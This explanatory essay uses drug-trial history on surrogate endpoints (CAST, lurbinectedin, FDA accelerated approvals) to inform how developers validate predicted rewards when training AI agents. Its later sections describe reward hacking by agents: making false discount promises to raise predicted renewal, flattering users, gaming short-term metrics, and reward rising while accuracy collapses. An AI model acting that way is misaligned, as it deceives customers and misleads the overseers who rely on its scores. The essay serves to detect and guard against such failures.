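People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. Those who have them are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the extra beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with three drugs, including encainide and flecainide.

The researchers first gave the drugs to each patient and measured the effect on their heartbeat. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). In 1,727 of them (75%), a drug suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients entered the main trial, so every patient in it had already shown the desired change in the surrogate. The researchers then randomly assigned them to receive the drug or a placebo.

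The researchers stopped testing encainide and flecainide after 56 of 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch also reports, was 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
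| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **63** | **26** |

Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused these deaths. The trial revealed the harm because it compared treated patients with a placebo group. Individual doctors would have struggled to notice it, because their patients' heart recordings improved and some deaths are expected after a heart attack.

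*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against flecainide after a heart attack, but argues that doctors have applied that warning to other heart conditions without direct evidence. Surrogates have also failed outside cardiology. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes how fluoride increased bone density in people with osteoporosis but led to more fractures.

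### A lung cancer drug approved in 2020

The FDA gave lurbinectedin accelerated approval in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy. It based the approval on how often tumours shrank and how long they stayed smaller. A first large trial failed to show longer survival, and in 2021 a law firm petitioned the FDA to withdraw the drug. FDAnews' *FDA Turns Down Withdrawal Petition for Lung Cancer Drug Approval* reports that the FDA refused because the trial had combined a lower dose of lurbinectedin with another drug.

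A second trial, LAGOON, tested the approved dose. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells the drug in the United States, announced that patients on lurbinectedin alone survived for a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. The death rate was 19% higher with lurbinectedin, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% lower to 48% higher, so the trial did not establish that the drug either lengthens or shortens life. Serious side effects were less common with lurbinectedin (35% compared with 64%).

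Some of the shortfall may come from differences between the patients in the two trials. LAGOON included people whose cancer had spread to the brain or spinal cord, while the trial behind the 2020 approval covered a narrower group. Among the 114 LAGOON patients with this spread, the death rate was 79% higher with lurbinectedin, but the drug showed no advantage even when they were excluded. Jazz Pharmaceuticals also notes that patients on standard chemotherapy did better than in the past.

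The FDA withdrew this approval on 30 September 2026 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Lurbinectedin remains approved as a maintenance treatment alongside another drug, because a separate trial found that adding it cut the death rate by 27%. A drug can therefore extend survival at one stage of a disease without showing that benefit at another.

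### How often the predictions held up

*Cancer Drugs Approved on the Basis of a Surrogate End Point and Subsequent Overall Survival* (Kim and Prasad, 2015) followed up 36 approvals that the FDA had based on surrogates between 2008 and 2012. Later trials showed longer survival for 5 of them and failed to show it for 18. For the other 13, the effect on survival was still unknown.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, also counted better quality of life as a success. They examined 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug and one use. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a benefit for 20 (43%) and no benefit for 19 (41%), while results for 7 (15%) were not yet available. Yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, so at least nine uses received regular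 approval without evidence that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

This is possible because a confirmatory trial can itself rely on a surrogate. Of the 48 conversions of approvals granted between 2013 and 2023, the FDA based 19 on overall survival and 28 on progression-free survival or tumour response. It granted the other despite a negative trial. Cliff told the AACR that conversion also makes it harder for the FDA to get further trials finished on time or to withdraw the drug.

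Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021), in *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials*, identified 18 uses of cancer drugs for which the confirmatory trial had failed or was never completed. The FDA had approved 15 of these because tumours shrank. In four cases, the drug also delayed progression, a second surrogate, but did not extend survival. One of the four was bevacizumab for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The FDA gave it regular approval because it delayed progression, although it improved neither survival nor quality of life.

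Six of the 18 uses were still approved in July 2021. When companies withdrew a use, they typically did so 1.6 years after the negative result. Gyawali and colleagues selected cases that had gone wrong, so their figures show how slowly regulators respond to failures but not how common failures are.

### The case for surrogates

Some surrogates have worked very well. Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, received accelerated approval in 2001 because it restored normal blood counts and greatly reduced the number of cells with the genetic fault that drives the disease. Most patients in its main trial were still alive ten years later. Regulators now approve new HIV drugs based on the amount of virus in the blood, and drug combinations that suppress the virus have prevented huge numbers of deaths. In both diseases, the surrogate tracks the cause of the illness, whereas the extra heartbeats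 after a heart attack may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart.

A regulator who waits for survival data can also delay patients' access to an effective drug by several years. Buyse and colleagues examined eight trials of a drug given after surgery for one type of breast cancer. It took about 6 years for a fifth of the patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for a fifth to die. Relapse was a reliable surrogate in these trials, since the treatments' effects on it explained 85% of the variation in their effects on survival.

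A good surrogate can also become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the effects of older treatments on progression-free survival explained 98% of the variation in their effects on overall survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that this may be because more effective treatments had become available for use after progression, so delaying progression mattered less for survival.

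The cohort figures also group drugs whose benefit is unproven with drugs that have none. For 13 of Kim and Prasad's 36 approvals, it was not yet known whether the drug helped. Even a completed trial can miss a real benefit, especially if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. But a company that already has regular approval has less reason to pay for a trial that might have an unfavorable result, so whether the drug helps may never be known.

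### The FDA's current position

The FDA's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends making overall survival the main endpoint "when feasible". This suits cancers that progress quickly, but may be impractical for slow cancers or where treatments are so effective that patients live for many years. Another endpoint can then be the main one, but the FDA still wants every randomised cancer trial to check whether the drug shortens survival, because some drugs acted against tumours but had side effects that outweighed the benefit.

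The guidance is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in April 2026. Commenters have asked for more freedom in choosing endpoints (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders ask for flexibility, more examples in FDA guidance on overall survival*). The FDA is still open to surrogates. In January 2026, it published another draft on using the number of cancer cells that remain after treatment to support accelerated approval in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

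The FDA showed how strict it can be when it rejected ivonescimab for a form of lung cancer on 15 November 2026, according to Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*. Adding the drug to chemotherapy had delayed progression or death by more than two months. BioSpace's *Summit’s Potential Keytruda Rival Gets November FDA Decision Date* reports that it also lowered the death rate by 21%, but that this narrowly missed statistical significance. The FDA had told Summit in 2025 that it would need a significant survival benefit. Ivonescimab may well extend life, so the rejection was as much a decision about who should bear the uncertainty as a judgement about the drug.

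### How far the comparison holds

Drugs and trained agents can both worsen an outcome through a route that the surrogate does not measure, as encainide did. Suppose the support agent learns to promise customers a discount that the company won't honour. The predicted chance of renewal rises because the transcript shows a delighted customer, but the customer discovers the broken promise a month later and leaves.

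The Prentice criterion describes this failure precisely. Here the treatment is the version of the agent, and the surrogate is the predicted chance of renewal. If conversations with a score of 0.8 led to renewal 80% of the time under the old version but only 60% under the new one, knowing the version would help predict renewal even when the score was known. The predictor would then no longer be a valid surrogate. Good calibration on the old version's conversations would not have revealed this.

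Training an agent also puts much more optimisation pressure on a predictor than drug development puts on a surrogate. Drug companies screen many compounds and keep those that do well on early measurements, but the compounds don't change in response to their results, as an agent does in training. At the 64 scored attempts per step that Yang and colleagues used, 100 training steps would give the agent 6,400 opportunities for over-optimisation. Many predictors also read text that the agent wrote, so the agent can influence its score by how it describes its results, whereas a surrogate measurement such as a scan includes no description written by the drug being tested. Surrogates failed in medicine under weaker pressure, so their history there gives no reason to expect predicted rewards to be safer.

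Agent developers, however, can usually check predictions against outcomes much more often than drug trials allow. The LAGOON trial compared three groups with a total of 724 patients, and its results came six years after the approval. A company with thousands of customers can randomly assign them to different versions of its agent and measure renewals every quarter. It can also replace a faulty version within days, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. This advantage shrinks as the outcome takes longer to observe. If an agent is rewarded for the predicted citations of its research ideas, developers may have to wait years to check the predictions, as with a cancer drug.

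Developers can't use the success rates of cancer drugs to estimate how often predicted rewards will work, because those rates depend on the diseases, the surrogates and the FDA's standards. The regulatory history is more informative about what happens after a decision based on a prediction. In *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, Hilzenrath (2026) found from FDA records that many companies are behind schedule or overdue on follow-up studies they are legally required to complete. Developers can also repeat the practice of confirming one surrogate with another, as Tong and colleagues did when they trained an agent on predicted citations and tested its ideas with votes from other language models.

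## Checking a predictor against outcomes that arrive late

The support company can compare its predictions with real renewals only 90 days after each conversation, and it keeps training the agent in the meantime. If it checks the predictor against whatever outcomes are in its database on a given day, it can badly misjudge the predictor's accuracy.

### Missing and outdated outcomes

A customer can cancel at any time but can renew only on day 90. Suppose 1,000 customers contacted support 30 days ago and 50 have since cancelled. All 50 known outcomes are failures, so a predictor fitted to them would predict that every customer cancels. Counting the other 950 as renewals would also be wrong, because some will cancel later. The simplest remedy is to use every conversation that is at least 90 days old and none that are newer. In sales, the successes come first, because a company learns of a purchase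 immediately but has to wait until the period ends to be sure that a customer won't buy.

The company also observes outcomes only for the replies it sends. Suppose the agent drafts four replies and the company sends the one with the highest predicted chance of renewal. If the predictor overrates a reply, the company sends it and eventually finds out. But the company doesn't send a good reply that the predictor underrates, so its records don't show that mistake. Research ideas that nobody tests cause the same problem.

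One remedy is to send a randomly chosen draft in 10% of cases, after removing any that could harm the customer. If all four drafts remain, the top-scoring one has a 92.5% chance of being sent and each of the others 2.5%. The company then weights each outcome by one divided by its draft's chance of being sent, so the outcome of a lower-scoring draft counts 40 times and that of the top one about 1.1 times. The weighted average estimates the renewal rate across all the drafts, but it is noisy because a few outcomes count so heavily. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, points out that some outcomes don't exist for everyone. For example, only people who buy something can be satisfied with their purchase. In such cases, it is safer to use an outcome that everyone has, such as revenue per customer with non-buyers counted as zero.

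Even complete outcomes come from an old version of the agent. If the company retrains the agent every week, it goes through about 13 versions in 90 days. Suppose version 20 starts promising discounts that the company won't honour. The first renewal figures for that version arrive when version 33 is in use, and the predictor may have rewarded false promises in every version in between.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that collecting more old labels may not solve this. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly has to compromise, and the best compromise for the old policy's outputs usually differs from the best one for the new policy's. They therefore give more weight to old examples that the new policy would be more likely to produce. For a conversation, the weight would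 be

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where *a*ₜ is the agent's *t*th word and *h*ₜ is everything before it. They refit the reward model with these weights after every set number of updates, without collecting new labels. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, this worked significantly better than standard training.

The method is harder to apply to long conversations. If the new agent is 1% more likely to choose each of 1,000 words, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so a single conversation could dominate the fit. Developers can shrink extreme weights, but this brings back some of the bias. If the old agent never made false promises, the predictor can't learn how customers react to them from that agent's conversations, however they are weighted.

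### The surrogate index

The company can shorten the wait with a surrogate index, which forecasts renewals from what customers do soon after the conversation. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, fit the index to past data, where *S* stands for the early measurements, *X* for background facts such as the size of the account, and *Y* for the late outcome:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\, X=x]$$

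If the company assigns customers to the old and new agents at random, the estimated effect on renewals is the difference in the average forecast:

$$\hat\tau = \bar\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu_{\text{old}}$$

For example, suppose past data show that the renewal rate is 2 percentage points higher for each extra day customers use the product in the first month, and 15 points lower among customers who complain again. If the new agent adds two days of use per customer and reduces the share of customers who complain again by 10 points, the index predicts that the renewal rate will rise by 2 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 5.5 points.

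This estimate is reliable only under two strong assumptions. First, customers with the same early measurements must be equally likely to renew whichever agent they dealt with, which is the Prentice criterion. Second, the link between the measurements and renewal must be the same in the past data as in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. The company can't test either assumption until renewals from the experiment arrive. Athey and colleagues show that a failure of comparability matters little if the treatment barely changes the early measurements. But an agent trained to improve those measurements will probably change them a lot, which makes the estimate more vulnerable to such a failure.

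Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. In the late 1980s, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues fitted an index to data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California, then checked how much early data from Riverside the index needed to recover this effect.

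| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index's forecast of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The forecast from six quarters of data was close to the real effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct nine-year estimate. A forecast that assumed the average effect so far would last would have been almost twice the real effect. The standard error is smaller because the index leaves out differences between people that the early measurements can't explain. This standard error doesn't account for the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

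But the researchers already knew the right answer when they concluded that six quarters were enough, and an evaluator in 1990 would not have known whether to stop at three. Their test rejected comparability at six quarters, even though the forecast was accurate. Without the assumption that the early measurements capture the programme's whole effect, six quarters of data would have been compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

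Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated this kind of test on nine long-running trials in development economics. Regardless of how they built the index, it tended to underestimate positive effects, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Its standard errors were, on average, 52% as large as those from the real outcomes. They suspect that important early measurements were missing. They also found no sign that the bias was smaller when the index predicted outcomes better in past data, so a developer can't choose an index by that accuracy alone.

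### Product experiments

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 changes to Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They compared an index based on the first 14 days of each test with the effect measured over 63 days. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit over the full period, and none was significantly harmful. Those beneficial changes made up 65% of all the changes with a significant benefit.

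The two methods reached the same conclusion about 95% of the time, but a rule that always predicted no effect would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the changes had no significant effect over 63 days. The task was also easier than forecasting renewals, because Netflix's outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days, including the first 14.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where academics and staff from 15 online platforms discussed such methods. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. Changes to content quality are one exception. When Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking of posts for a random group of users, those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. An agent that learns to flatter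 its users could plausibly produce the same pattern.

Participants also warned about *metric gaming*. If activity after seven days predicts activity after 60, a team could send a notification every seven days and raise seven-day activity without raising 60-day activity. Training on a surrogate index rewards an agent whenever it finds such a trick, but neither the Netflix tests nor the development trials involved a system trained to raise the index.

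A surrogate index can also be badly wrong when it misses a small effect. Chen reanalysed an experiment in which a shop sent marketing emails to a random two thirds of 64,000 customers. The index used website visits to forecast purchases. The emails brought in more visitors, but they also raised the share of visitors who bought something from 5.4% to 6.4%. The index missed this rise in the share of buyers and underestimated the increase in purchases by about 25%. In repeated tests with 20% of the purchases visible, its 95% intervals contained the full-data result only 7% of the time. A statistical test for this kind of error detected it in only 11% of the repetitions, so passing such a test is weak evidence that the index works.

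The index can be too high as well as too low. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains that the index attributes the effects of later investments to early measurements. For example, if account managers offer discounts to customers who use the product often, the index attributes the resulting renewals to product use. It would then overestimate the benefit of an agent that increases use when no discounts follow.

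### Correcting predictions with random audits

When the true outcome is expensive as well as late, a developer can obtain it for a random sample of the work. Suppose a developer predicts whether each of 10,000 repairs to customers' systems will last 90 days, and can pay engineers to inspect 400 of them. The predicted success rate is 74% for all the repairs and 75% for the 400, but the engineers find that only 66% of the 400 lasted. The predictions for the sample were 9 points too high on average, so the developer lowers its overall estimate from 74% to 65%.

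This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{checked}} + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

where *ȳ* is an average outcome and *f̄* an average prediction. With λ = 1, this gives 0.66 + (0.74 − 0.75) = 0.65. With λ = 0, it ignores the predictor. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the most precise estimate, so a useless predictor does little harm.

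The inspections alone would give a standard error of 2.4 points. If the differences between outcomes and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.40, adding the predictions reduces the standard error to 2.0 points. Matching that with inspections alone would take about 560 of them. The gain depends on the correlation between predictions and outcomes, and at a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited predictions can reduce the variance by only 25%. In Chen's email example, PPI++ was only about 3% more precise than the visible purchases alone, but it was almost unbiased and its intervals were reliable.

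The correction makes the estimate of the agent's average performance more accurate, but it doesn't improve the rewards, because subtracting 9 points from every score leaves all the advantages unchanged. To improve the rewards, the company has to learn which kinds of repair the predictor overrates, then refit the predictor.

The company may want to inspect some kinds of repair more often, such as those with uncertain or suspiciously high scores. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, describe how to do this without biasing the estimate:

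$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(y_i - \hat m_i)\right]$$

Here *m̂*ᵢ is the prediction for repair *i*, φᵢ is its chance of inspection, and *R*ᵢ is 1 if the engineers inspect it and 0 otherwise. If they inspect a repair that had a 10% chance of inspection, its prediction error counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar repairs that nobody inspected. The estimate is right on average however bad the predictor is, as long as the company sets the chances in advance, never sets one to zero and doesn't fit the predictions to the outcomes they are checked against.

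Random audits are especially useful when a judge's errors depend on what the agent does. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judges of web-browsing agents recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Error rates measured on one agent may therefore be wrong for another. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected each agent's score using the same two error rates. The corrected success rates had average errors of up to 24.5 points, and none of the 250 repetitions ranked all four agents correctly. With random audits, no agent's average error exceeded 0.3 points.

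Outcomes that arrive first aren't a random sample. Chen simulated an experiment in which only the earliest 20% of participants had known outcomes and the treatment's effect changed over time. PPI++ underestimated the effect by 34%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 57% of the time. When the same number of outcomes came from randomly chosen participants, the intervals were reliable. The support company's situation resembles the first case, because all its complete outcomes come from older versions of the agent.

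### Testing the predictor on the current agent

Developers often test a predictor on held-out data, which are past examples they didn't use to fit it. For the support company, this would show how well the predictor handles new conversations with the old agent. But the predictor's errors can change during training, as CUAJudge's did when it went from too strict to too lenient.

A check on the current agent's own work measures the predictor where its scores affect training, but it needs enough outcomes. Suppose 100 of the current version's conversations have known outcomes and the predictor was right about 80. The standard error is

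$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. It takes 1,600 outcomes to reduce the standard error to 1 point. The company should also compare the result with a simple rule. If 80% of customers renew, someone who always predicts renewal is right 80% of the time too.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, could check a predictor throughout training because their mathematics problems had known answers. They calibrated a judging model on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then used its estimated probabilities as rewards for a small model. They also compared each of the small model's 25,600 answers with the answer key, but only for monitoring. The judge's expected calibration error on these answers was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same language model. The small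 model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when rewards came from the answer key.

In another run, the check also showed that the judge's estimates were too high on problems that the small model usually failed. The judge gave the model's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. A developer who had looked only at the overall calibration in the first run could have missed this. The support company could keep a similar record for each version, fill in the renewals 90 days later, and see when the predictor's errors began to grow and in which kinds of conversation.

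### A workable schedule

Before training, the company can run a *backtest*, in which it picks a past date, fits the predictor using only the outcomes known by then, and forecasts the results of later conversations. It should also check whether the predictor would have picked the better version of the agent, since the company has to make that choice. Netflix did something similar with 123 past experiments, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). Because of the results, Netflix adopted a new early measurement, which it then computed for 257 tests.

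Sigerson and colleagues describe two problems with such archives. Companies tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, so the long ones include few serious failures. Chance can also make a predictor look better than it is. If one version happened to get happier customers, both its early measurements and its renewals would be higher. The company can avoid this by randomly splitting each version's customers into two halves, then comparing the predicted effect in one half with the observed effect in the other.

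During training, the company can keep a *randomised holdout*, a random group of new customers who deal with a frozen earlier version for the full 90 days. Another random group deals with a frozen recent version. Comparing the two groups' renewals shows whether the predicted improvement was real, even if prices or the season also affected renewals. With a renewal rate of 60%, the company would need about 4,300 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change, but only about 400 for a 10-point change. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments of this kind.

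Each week, another group of conversations reaches 90 days. The company can refit the predictor on most of these outcomes and keep a random share for testing. It can also fit the predictor to a surrogate index measured 30 days after each conversation. These labels come from conversations with an agent about four versions old instead of 13, and the company can correct the index as the renewals arrive.

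Renewals arrive too late to stop a training run that goes wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, trains a model using an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work. Late in training, accuracy collapsed while the predicted reward kept rising. Adding true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping when validation accuracy fell would also have avoided it, but a company that waits 90 days for outcomes can't measure that accuracy in time.

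The company therefore needs a stopping rule based on faster evidence, and it should write the rule down before training starts. For example, it could pause training when the predicted reward rises for several weeks but the 30-day index doesn't, or when random inspections of early results show that the predictions are more than 5 points too high. It could also limit how much the agent may change before renewals confirm an earlier improvement. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreements between verifiers, and work that scores unusually well but has little independent support. If training stops under the rule, the company can return to the last version whose renewals held up.

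Checking the results every week adds another risk of error, because an ordinary 95% interval is designed for a single check. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of audits and recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 attempts. The ordinary intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the series, compared with 99.5% for wider intervals designed for repeated checking. The wider intervals are guaranteed only while the agent stays the same, so the company has to start a new series of audits for each version.
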